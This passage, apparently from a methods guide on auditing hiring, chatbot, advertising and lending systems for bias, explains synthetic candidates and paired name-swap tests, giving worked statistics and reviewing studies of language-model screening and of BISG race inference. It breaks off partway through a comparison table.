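Synthetic candidates are useful when a tool has not been launched, when an existing tool has a new version, or when an employer has no usable records. They also help with testing rare groups, because an auditor can create as many candidates from each group as the test needs. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024), on a résumé-ranking tool from the company Gem, covers more than 11,000 real applicants of known race. Only 19 were Native American and 21 were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, too few for the audit to report a ratio for either group. FairNow has used synthetic candidates to test for disability and gender identity, which are hard to infer from a name and address.

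Synthetic candidates work less well when the system judges behaviour that is hard to invent, such as the way a person edits code during a test. For an interviewing tool that listens to applicants, typed answers from a language model would leave out accents and any transcription errors. Synthetic candidates are also the wrong choice for an employer that wants to know whether its past decisions harmed anyone.

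The main ethical argument for test data is that nobody has to guess a real person's race or gender. The auditor also needs no confidential files, which reduces the privacy risk and saves time. These advantages matter most where the law forbids inferring such attributes or where a wrong guess would be hurtful.

Critics reply that invented people cannot show what happened to real ones. *The Biased Truth About AI Interviews and AEDTs* (2026), a blog post by a prospective buyer of an AI interviewer, complains that AI systems are testing other AI systems on hypothetical interviews instead of real-world performance. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study of 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 150 employers, all screened by one vendor's tool. The researchers found that the tool increased racial bias and repeatedly shut the same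 people out of jobs. An audit of invented candidates for one employer could not have identified those people.

The reply is decisive if the audit is meant to measure an outcome disparity, but the method can still be useful for finding out how a system responds. Some auditors combine the two kinds of evidence. A platform in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses independent test data alongside records of live use, though its provider admits that the data are sometimes insufficient for certain groups.

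A published summary should let the reader see which kind of evidence each figure rests on. For the tool that penalises career gaps, it could read:

We wrote CVs from templates for 1,000 invented men and 1,000 invented women, signalled sex by first name, and screened them with the tool. When 10% of the men and 40% of the women had a career gap, as in our pilot study, the impact ratio for women was 0.74 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.82). When gaps were equally common in both groups, the ratio was 1.0. We have not measured selection rates among real applicants.

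## Running paired tests

An auditor who only wants to know whether a system responds to a group signal can run a paired test, in which two versions of an application differ only in that signal. The test does not require a realistic pool of applicants.

### From housing testers to name swaps

*The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces paired testing to the mid-twentieth century, when researchers sent actors to apply for jobs, and says the method later spread to housing. In a housing test, a Black tester and a White tester ask the same agent about the same flat, giving the same income and household size, and each notes what the agent offers. But two people never behave exactly alike, so a difference in what they are offered may have nothing to do with race.

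Written applications avoid that problem. In the best-known study, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. CVs with names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies for a 2022 study and found a gap of 1.6 points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

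An employer would notice two identical CVs under different names, so field researchers vary the CVs and assign the names at random. Most screening software judges each application separately, so an auditor can submit the same CV under two names and repeat the test thousands of times.

### The procedure

1. Choose the group signal. It should be something the system receives in normal use, usually a name. An explicit field such as "gender: female" is a stronger signal, but real applications may not contain one. Use many names for each group, so that the result does not depend on any one of them.
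2. Check how people read it. Ask people in the country concerned which race, sex, age and social class each name suggests, and drop the names on which they disagree.
3. Hold everything else fixed, including the job advertisement, the software version and its settings. Change the name wherever it recurs, for instance in an email address or a reference.
4. Randomise the order of the two candidates if the system compares them with each other.
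5. Repeat each test, and also run some CVs several times under the same name to see how much the output varies by itself.
6. Analyse the results by pair, instead of comparing two separate groups.

The CVs can be invented or real (Gaebler and colleagues altered real applications to a school district).

The order in which two people are presented can affect a model's choice as much as the group signal. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, describes a test in which 20 language models chose between two people for promotions, loans and other benefits. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of cases and the first-listed person in 57.2%. Rozado presented each pair twice with the genders swapped, so that men and women came first equally often. Assuming the two effects add up, the models would have chosen the woman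 about 64% of the time if she had always come first. If she had always come second, the effects would have almost cancelled out, and the models would have chosen her about 49% of the time.

Repeated runs show how much of a difference is random. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports how often a model's decision on whether to give a patient a strong opioid changed when the name changed, and how often it changed when the researchers ran the model again with the same name. Ministral 3's decision changed in 8.6% of the name comparisons and 16.0% of the reruns. In all four models tested, a new name changed the decision no more often than a rerun did. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the runs in each name comparison shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) and the reruns did not. The researchers therefore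 repeated the comparison with different seeds.

An auditor can still run a paired test when decisions vary randomly, because the variation should favour each name equally often. But the auditor cannot treat every changed decision as a response to the name.

### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose an auditor runs each of 1,000 CVs through a screening tool twice, once with a name that suggests a White applicant and once with a name that suggests a Black applicant. The table gives the number of pairs with each result.

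| | Black-named version selected | Black-named version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White-named version selected | 400 | 40 |
| White-named version rejected | 20 | 540 |

The tool selects 440 (44%) of the White-named CVs and 420 (42%) of the Black-named ones. The impact ratio is 42/44, or 0.95, which easily passes the four-fifths rule.

In 940 pairs, both versions got the same decision, so these pairs do not show which name the tool favours. The evidence is in the other 60, called discordant pairs. If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and the 60 would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that. If b is the number of pairs in which the tool selected only the White-named version, and c the number in which it selected only the Black-named version, the test statistic is

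(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67

A value this large would occur only about 1% of the time if the name had no effect (p ≈ 0.01). Gao and colleagues use a slightly stricter version that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring. Their version gives 6.02 here (p ≈ 0.014).

The p-value is not the probability that the tool is fair, and it does not measure the size of the effect. The size is the gap of 2 percentage points, whose 95% interval is

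(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

where n is the number of pairs. Here this gives 0.5 to 3.5 points.

The impact ratio shows that the two selection rates are close, and the test shows that the small difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The four-fifths rule, which applies to disparate impact, would flag this tool only if the Black-named rate fell below 35.2%. But a tool that rejects some people because their names suggest that they are Black raises a question of disparate treatment, however close the overall rates are.

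The number of pairs affects the test statistic but not the ratio. With 100 pairs split in the same proportions, the tool would select only the White-named version in 4 pairs and only the Black-named version in 2. The ratio would still be 0.95, but the statistic would be 0.67, too small to be evidence of a difference. With very many pairs, a gap too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant.

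If the auditor ignored the pairing and treated the results as two unrelated groups of 1,000, the 2-point gap would have a margin of error of 4.3 points and would look like chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size, the auditor needs about 1,200 pairs, compared with about 9,600 candidates in each of two unrelated groups.

Two further checks help with interpretation:

- Pairs that share a CV or a job advertisement are not independent, just like synthetic candidates that share a profile. Gao and colleagues tested four pairs on each job advertisement, so they resampled whole advertisements to calculate their intervals.
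- An even split does not prove that the name had no effect. If the tool selected only the White-named version in 300 pairs and only the Black-named version in another 300, the statistic would be zero, although the decision changed in 60% of pairs. The cause could be random variation, or the tool could favour White names for some jobs and Black names for others. Reruns would reveal the first, and separate results for each type of job would reveal the second.

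### What names signal besides race

A first name can also suggest a person's age, social class, religion or country of origin. If a tool marks down a CV headed "Latisha", the cause may be the race the name suggests, the class, or both. Armstrong and colleagues tried to separate these by choosing names that people had rated in earlier research. The names clearly suggested one race and sex, were about equally likely to seem working class or middle class, and were unlikely to suggest an immigrant. This left only four names for each combination of race and sex, so the result depends heavily on those names.

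Language models split rare words into several pieces before processing them, which complicates paired tests. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of search software, reports that the names split this way are concentrated in its Asian, Black and Hispanic lists. An auditor could therefore mistake a response to unfamiliar spelling for a response to race. The study also includes tests that keep the name Emily and change a number, an adjective or an institution, and one that replaces Emily with an invented string. With controls like these, an auditor can measure how much a score moves after a change with no racial meaning.

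Studies also use different lists of names. Gao and colleagues used names that earlier field experiments had selected as distinctively Black or White. Rozado used the 200 most common names in each ethnic group, many of which are probably common in other groups too, so they are a weaker signal of ethnicity. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) tests models on simulated enquiries to librarians, picking each surname at random and then assigning a race according to the surname's racial breakdown. A surname shared by Black and White people can then appear in both groups, which would make any response to race look smaller. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the broader point that the choice of cue can change a study's conclusions.

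Many people's names signal no group. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) report in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* that 48% of Americans named Williams are Black and 46% are White. A test that uses only distinctively Black names therefore measures an effect that many Black applicants do not face, and the auditor should not present the result as the average effect on all Black applicants.

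### What the hiring studies found

Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 tested language models on hiring and similar decisions, with conflicting results.

Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which score each résumé by how similar it is to a job description. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and gave every résumé first names associated with Black or White men or women, always with the surname Williams. For each job, they selected the top 10% of résumés and checked whether each group appeared equally often. Across the 27 tests for race, one for each model and occupation, White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% and Black-associated names in 8.6%. When they compared only men, White names did better in all 27. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which re-analyses the data, describes 39,814 combinations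 of a job description and a set of 80 equally qualified candidates.

The 85.1% is a share of tests, so it does not show how large the gaps were. The figure also depends on how common the names are. In the main experiment, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to mirror the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used names of equal frequency, the pattern reversed, and Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

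The first version captures the disadvantage that real Black applicants with rarer names face if a model favours familiar names. The second comes closer to isolating the racial association of the name. Neither adjustment is exact, because the frequencies count every use of a word, and the lists include May, Hope, Kenya and Jackson, which have other uses.

Armstrong and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (version 1106) to score CVs for ten occupations, under 32 names, on a scale from 1 to 100. They used separate prompts for an overall rating, the likelihood of an interview and the likelihood of hiring, and ran each combination 50 times, for 48,000 scores. With the rating prompt, White names scored 1.1 points higher than Asian names, 0.9 higher than Black names and 0.8 higher than Hispanic names. With the other two prompts, scores did not differ significantly by race.

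They had also planned to use CVs labelled "anonymous" or "anonymized" as a baseline. CVs with these two labels received different scores from each other and from the named CVs, so the researchers left the unnamed CVs out. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a CV without a name is a neutral comparison.

Rozado gave 20 models pairs of documents, such as two promotion reviews or two mortgage applications, and asked which person to choose. Besides the name, each document had a field that stated the person's gender or ethnicity. The models chose women 56.4% of the time with the gender field and 54.1% with only the names. When they had to pick someone for a bad outcome, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose men 51.3% of the time. In the ethnicity experiment, they chose White candidates very slightly less often, and this difference disappeared without the ethnicity field. Language models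 wrote all the documents, which may make them less varied than real ones.

Gao and colleagues asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 Black–White pairs, using about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model from 2023, favoured White names. Nine models favoured Black names, although two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no significant gap. The table shows seven of the 14.

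| Model | Share of candidates given a "yes" | Gap (White minus Black, points) | Only White-named version selected | Only Black-named version selected | Discordant share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 3.8% |
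| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | −0.16 (not significant) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |

Gao and colleagues point out that the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among real employers. But the model's answer was yes for 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio is about 0.98. The gap looks more serious in rejection rates, which were roughly 10% for Black-named candidates and 8% for White-named ones.

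GPT-oss-120b's decisions differed between the two names in 11.7% of pairs, with each race favoured almost equally often. The model does not systematically favour either race, but a candidate might still get a different answer under another name.

The results for gender follow a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the other 12 models tested, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap.

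### Why the results disagree

The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same task and prompt, so differences in the results come from the models. Among OpenAI's models, the gap was 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023, 0.61 in favour of Black names in 2024, and almost zero in 2026. The researchers suggest that the later stage of training, which teaches a model how to respond to people, first overcorrected the bias and then reduced it. They did not test this explanation, and one model from 2023 is weak evidence about a whole generation. Two Llama models released in the same year also differ, with a gap of 3.01 points for the smaller and 0.16 for the larger.

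Wilson and Caliskan tested three models adapted to match documents, only one of which, GritLM, was also adapted to generate text. The models may therefore have missed most of the training that could have changed the later chat models. Their results are thus compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, and a company that ranks CVs with an embedding model should not rely on favourable results for chat models.

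The task also matters, because making a tool choose between candidates can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. Suppose a tool scores CVs from 0 to 100 and a White-sounding name adds half a point. If the tool accepts every CV that scores 70 or more, the name changes the decision only for CVs just below 70, perhaps 2% of them. If the tool must instead choose the better of two otherwise identical CVs, it picks the White-named one every time. The same half-point bias therefore produces a gap in selection rates of about 2 percentage points in the first audit and 100 in the second.

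Rozado's pairwise choices and Wilson and Caliskan's top-10% cut-off both amplify group differences to some degree. Rozado also cites an earlier study in which models favoured women when comparing two CVs but came close to parity when they assessed each CV separately. The amplification is real if the employer uses the tool to rank people, so the auditor should test the tool on the task the employer uses it for.

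The prompt can change a paired test's result even when the model stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues found a racial gap with one of their three prompts. Their interview prompt, which produced no significant racial gap, was the most similar to the one Gao and colleagues gave another version of GPT-3.5. But Gao and colleagues also used far more names and pairs, so they could detect smaller effects, and they gave the model only the employer, job title, location and date from each advertisement. Without a description of the work to compare candidates against, a model may rely more on irrelevant details.

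No study has varied the model, the task, the prompt and the names together, so how much each contributes to the disagreement is unknown. An employer cannot use published results to judge its own tool. It has to test its own configuration, and repeat the test when the model, prompt or cut-off changes.

### Swapping names in chatbot conversations

A chatbot usually answers with text, so there is no decision to count. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), most of them at OpenAI, adapted the paired test to this case in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They resubmitted about 1.1 million real requests from paying ChatGPT users, each with a different user name stored in the chatbot's settings or memory, and compared the answers. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next.

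Another model, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of answers without the names attached, because when it had the names it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.

The researchers subtract the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes because a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. One request concerned "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering by chance, and in another 25% the reverse will happen, so the net rate is zero. If women get education projects 60%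 of the time and men 40%, the stereotype appears in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and its reverse in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The net rate is 20%, which equals the difference between 60% and 40%, just as the difference between the two kinds of discordant pair in the hiring example equals the gap in selection rates.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of chats for all six OpenAI models tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race.

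These figures depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which the researchers checked against human raters. The correlation was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but only 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names, so the results for race are less reliable. Rates were also about twice as high when the name was in the chatbot's memory as when it was in the user's custom instructions.

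At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, so name bias could not have affected the rest unless the system inferred the user's group in some other way.

Outside auditors cannot replay private chats, but they can run the same test on public collections of chatbot requests, two of which the researchers also used. Other researchers have used paired tests to study tone. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) argues that refusal rates have become a poor measure of fairness as they approach zero. Two users may get the same facts, but in a warmer or more confident answer for one of them. The study keeps the request fixed, changes only the description of the user, and compares refusals, politeness, hedging and negative tone across the paired answers.

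### What a name test misses

A system can ignore names and still disadvantage a group. The tool that penalises career gaps, for example, would pass any paired test of names. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that name-swapping tests of chatbots have the same limit, since people in different groups write differently and ask about different things, and swapping the name changes neither.

Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, ran both kinds of comparison on transcripts of practice job interviews. With names and places removed, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 99 transcripts from Indian job seekers lower than 95 transcripts from the UK on whether to hire the person, the impression they made and how well they told a story. On a five-point scale, the UK transcripts scored about 0.4 points higher for hiring, even after the researchers controlled for features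 such as sentence length and vocabulary. They then had GPT-4o score each of 50 Indian transcripts under eight kinds of name, which varied by gender, caste and region, and found that the names had no robust effect.

The gap between the countries may have causes other than bias. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more experience to talk about. Automatic transcription errors may also have affected the Indian transcripts more. But a name test alone would not have revealed the gap.

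Deleting names does not solve the problem either. Wilson and Caliskan cite a 2022 study by Parasurama and Sedoc in which women's résumés more often contained words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained words such as "repaired" and "competed". These differences correlated with who got hired.

An auditor who suspects a particular feature can run a paired test on it directly, for instance by adding a two-year career gap to one copy of each CV. The result shows how much the gap lowers any applicant's chance of selection.

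## Comparing the results of different methods

A few studies have applied two methods to the same system or data, and their results help to explain why methods disagree.

### Impact ratios and paired tests on 801 teaching applications

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used both methods on language models that rated applicants for teaching jobs. They obtained 1,373 applications to a Texas school district through a public records request, kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, and transcribed the interviews with software. Of these applicants, 67% were women; 45% were Black, 39% White and 10% Hispanic. Each model read the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript, then wrote a summary and gave a hiring score from 1 to 5. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use language models to rate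 applicants itself.

To calculate impact ratios, the researchers needed each applicant's race and sex. They had no self-reported data, so a coder judged both from the videos. A second coder checked 50 applicants and agreed on gender in 98% of cases and on race in 90%. The researchers counted an applicant as selected if the score from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reached a cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, the model selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants. With a cut-off of 4, it selected White applicants more often, and men and women about equally. With a cut-off of 3, it selected all the groups at nearly equal rates.

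Chance could account for much of this. About 23% of applicants scored 5 (the figure is approximate because the published shares for the four scores add up to 110%). Suppose the model gave 23% of every group a score of 5. With roughly 360 Black and 310 White applicants, the ratio of their selection rates would fall between 0.76 and 1.32 in 95% of samples. For the roughly 80 Hispanic applicants compared with White applicants, the range would be 0.64 to 1.57. A model that ignored race could easily fail the four-fifths rule on these data.

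For the paired tests, the researchers removed names, titles, pronouns and colleges from each application, along with details such as a mention of a husband. They made eight versions of it, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Each version got one of 20 names typical of its group and one of three similar Texas universities, picked at random. When the researchers asked the models for the invented applicant's race and gender, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases.

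Nearly all the models scored the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and most scored the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) describes this as a slight preference for women and non-White candidates. In its supplement, which covers eleven models, hiring rates differ by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the highest cut-offs. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview, told the model to follow EEOC guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

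The paired tests could detect such small differences because they compared versions of the same application, which cancelled out the large variation in scores between teachers. Each model also scored 1,602 Black and 1,602 White versions of the same 801 applications, whereas the ratios were based on only about 310 White applicants.

The two methods also measure different things. With a cut-off of 4, the real White applicants did better than the Black and Hispanic ones, although GPT-3.5 favoured names from those groups in the paired tests. Both results can be true if the White applicants had résumés or interviews that the model rated more highly. Consistent with this, removing names and pronouns from the real applications barely changed the impact ratios, so any gap among the real applicants came mostly from the rest of the application. The model could still have responded to race, because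 a classifier could predict applicants' race and gender from the redacted text almost as well as from the full text.

Impact ratios also varied greatly between models, largely because some models gave higher scores than others. Almost all of the eleven models would fail the four-fifths rule at some cut-off. An auditor who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could pass or fail nearly any of them.

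### The same models, asked in three ways

The form of the question can affect the result even when every test is paired. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five current models judge invented applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care, with names that signalled race and sex. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four candidates. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking.

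That reversal did not recur. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names. The yes-or-no decisions favored White names by 0.2 percentage points, on a selection rate of 56%, and the rankings showed no clear difference. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the rankings, the first-listed candidate gained about 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial group gained.

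Ranking identical applications was uninformative because the models could declare ties, and they tied every set of candidates who differed only in name. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. The researchers obtained usable rankings only by mixing applications of different quality and balancing which names appeared on which applications.

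### Ad delivery when the auditor infers race

Imputed race can also hide a real disparity. Outside auditors of advertising platforms often run two ads at the same time to the same audience and compare who sees them. Unlike in a paired test as defined here, the auditor changes the ad and not the person. If the platform shows a job ad to a smaller share of Black users than a neutral ad, its delivery algorithm is probably the cause, because competition from other advertisers and differences in who is online affect both ads alike.

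The platform reports only totals, so the auditor must know the racial make-up of the audience beforehand. Outside the states whose voter records include race, the auditor has to infer it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) examined the effects of this inference in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*. They applied BISG with a cut-off of 0.5 to 100,000 North Carolina voters. Of the people it labelled Black, about half were Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled White, 14% were Black.

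Suppose an auditor targets a job ad and a neutral ad at 15,000 people labelled Black and 15,000 labelled White, and each ad reaches about 6.5% of them. The platform shows the job ad to Black users 10% less often than that and to everyone else 10% more often. It shows the neutral ad to everyone equally.

| Method | Black share of job ad's viewers | Black share of neutral ad's viewers | Difference (points) | Test statistic (1.64 needed) |
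|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race known | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Race inferred, no correction | 48.3% | 50.0% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Race inferred, corrected | 28.8% | 33.1% | 4.3 | 2.9 |

The auditor would miss a skew using inferred race that is plain when race is known. Imana and colleagues proved that labelling errors in this setting always shrink the measured skew and never create one where none exists. The proof assumes that the platform responds to people's actual race, or to behaviour closely related to it, rather than to the names and addresses that BISG uses. In their simulations with an audience of 10,000, auditors who ignored the errors missed skews of roughly 4 to 13 points that they would have found with known race.

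The correction works like the regression for two neighbourhoods described earlier. The auditor knows how many people labelled Black and how many labelled White saw the ad, and what share of each group is actually Black. Two equations then give the rates at which the ad reached Black people (5.85% here) and everyone else (7.15%), and the auditor uses these rates to recalculate the Black share of each ad's viewers. The corrected shares are near a third because only 32% of the audience the auditor believed was half Black is actually Black.

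The correction estimates the size of the skew well, but its significance test finds skew too often. If the platform had no skew, chance would produce a labelled difference of 1.7 points or more in about one audit in seven. The correction would turn each of these into a difference of 4 points or more, which would count as significant. Imana and colleagues note that their method models only the expected error, and they leave its variance to future work. Until that variance is modelled, the uncorrected test is safer for judging whether a skew exists, since labelling errors affect both ads equally, and the correction is useful for estimating its size. In this example, the auditor would need an audience of about 70,000 for the uncorrected result to reach significance on average.

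Raising the BISG cut-off to 0.7 reduced the share of White people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, and the simulated auditors missed fewer skews. In lending, however, a higher cut-off can make the estimate worse because the people who remain are unrepresentative. With paired ads, the same people receive both ads, but the result still describes only those people.

### Testing BISG on mortgages with known race

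The dispute over the Ally case was partly about how much BISG distorts estimates of differences in interest rates. Researchers can measure this distortion with mortgage records, which contain both reported race and the price of the loan.

In *Fair Lending*, Baines and Courchane (2014) ran such a test for the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a trade group for consumer lenders. They compared average interest rates by race across about 190,000 mortgages, with no controls, first using reported race and then BISG. The table gives each group's rate relative to that of White borrowers, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

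| Group | Reported race | BISG | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.1 | 26.4 | 87% |
| Hispanic | 19.0 | 29.7 | 56% |
| Asian | −5.2 | −7.3 | 40% |

In this test, BISG got the direction of the gap right for every group but exaggerated its size. Baines and Courchane attribute the exaggeration to errors that vary with credit score and income. With a cut-off of 0.8, BISG identified only 24% of Black applicants, and it was more likely to miss those with high incomes and good credit. In census tracts less than 10% Black, it missed 98% of Black applicants.

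BISG also overcounted. Its probabilities for 292,000 applicants added up to 32,415 Black applicants, but only 23,036 had reported being Black. This is probably because BISG starts from the whole population, and Black households are less likely to own homes. If an agency multiplied an inflated number of borrowers by an inflated gap, its estimate of the total harm could be about 2.6 times too high (1.41 × 1.87). The trade group had an interest in this result, but the CFPB's own 2014 test on mortgage data had also overcounted Black applicants, by about a fifth.

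The error may not be the same size for car loans. In 2012, Black households made up 13% of US households, 6% of those that financed a new vehicle, and 14.4% of those that financed a used one. BISG would therefore heavily overcount Black borrowers in a portfolio of new-car loans, but hardly at all in a portfolio of used-car loans.

The 87% also applies to one way of using BISG, in which Baines and Courchane put the probabilities into a regression. They describe this as the bureau's own method, and according to Fisher and colleagues, Zhang assumed the same about the bureau in a 2018 study. Such a regression can overstate a gap, as in the tax study. A weighted estimate from the same loans would have been lower, and might have been too low, as it was for approvals in Chen and colleagues' mortgage test.

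*Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) compared several proxies with reported race in mortgage data. BISG predicted race better than surname or location alone. Assigning each borrower to the most probable group gave more accurate estimates of price gaps than the usual practices did. In small-business lending, *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors* reports that BISG errors made measured approval gaps 43% too small. Neither study establishes whether proxy errors generally make gaps look larger or smaller.

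A later study for the Chicago Fed used surname and location proxies on CFPB data and concluded that dealers' racial animus was the likely reason Black borrowers paid higher rates. AFSA, a trade group, replied in *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) that the study relied on a flawed proxy and overlooked the complexity of the market.

### What controlling for credit adds and hides

Baines and Courchane also analysed 8.2 million car loans from 2012 and 2013, for which only BISG was available. Among the loans on which dealers could add a markup, contracts that BISG attributed to Black buyers had markups 16.9 basis points higher than those it attributed to White buyers. The gap fell to 5.4 basis points when they compared buyers in the same of four credit-score bands, but rose to 19.8 when they instead compared buyers in the same metropolitan area. After they controlled for credit-score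 band, metropolitan area, loan length and whether the car was new, the gaps for Black, Hispanic and Asian buyers were 6 to 9 basis points, or less than a dollar a month.

The fall from 16.9 to 5.4 has two possible explanations that cannot be distinguished with these data. BISG's errors depend on credit score, so controlling for the score removes some of the error. But the control also removes any real difference that arises through credit score. If dealers mark up loans more for people with poor credit, and Black buyers have poor credit more often, the controlled gap will be small even though Black buyers pay more.

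Whether that difference should count depends on what justifies a markup. The lender has already priced the borrower's risk into the minimum rate, so the markup covers something else. Baines and Courchane argue that credit score also stands in for legitimate factors, such as whether the buyer had a competing offer. However, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for different loan prices and have rejected "market forces". On that view, controlling for bargaining position hides part of the disparity the audit is supposed to find.

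Mortgage data with reported race remove the first ambiguity. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024) covers nearly all US mortgage applications and uses measures of creditworthiness that earlier industry-wide data lacked. Controlling for creditworthiness shrank the gaps in approval and price, but they remained economically meaningful.

If an automated lending model sets prices from a list of variables that excludes race, an auditor who controls for every variable on the list will find no effect of race, because those variables completely determine the price. The auditor would get this result even if the model systematically misjudged one group's risk.

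Coots and colleagues therefore compared profits. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn about the same return, and a group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much. They studied 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019, inferring race with BISG and gender from first names. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

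Black borrowers and men paid less than their risk warranted, and women paid more. The lender's target returns for Black and male borrowers were among the highest, so the mispricing did not come from accepting lower returns from safer borrowers. The researchers could not see the lender's risk score, so they trained their own model on the same variables. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. A model that also used race and gender would correct both errors, but it would lower approval rates for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Fair-lending law forbids such a model.

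An impact ratio on the same loans would compare the prices that groups pay, which can differ even when every price matches the borrower's risk. The profit test covers only people who got loans, so it would not detect a lender that rejected some Black applicants at random and priced the others fairly. It also depends on BISG here, and the profit gap could be somewhat off if BISG's errors vary with credit scores, as they did in the mortgage data. Coots and colleagues got similar results when they assigned each borrower the most probable race.

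### Four systems and four methods

The table covers four hypothetical hiring tools. Groups A and B are the same size. Group A makes up 70% of applicants in one postcode and 30% in the other. Each figure is A's selection rate minus B's, in percentage points.

- The imputation column is the weighted estimate from postcode alone.
- The self-reported sample is random, with 300 answers from each group.
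- For synthetic candidates, "identical" means that both groups have the same postcodes, career gaps and qualifications, and "realistic" means that these differ as they do among real applicants.
- The paired test changes only the name, and every name clearly signals a group.

| Tool | Real selection rates (A, B) | Imputation | Self-reported sample | Synthetic candidates | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
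| Reads names: selects 50% of people with A names and 40% with B names | 50%, 40% | 1.6 | 10 ± 8 | 10, identical or realistic | 10 |
| Uses postcode: selects 60% from one and 30% from the other | 51%, 39% | 12 | 12 ± 8 | 0 identical, 12 realistic | 0 |
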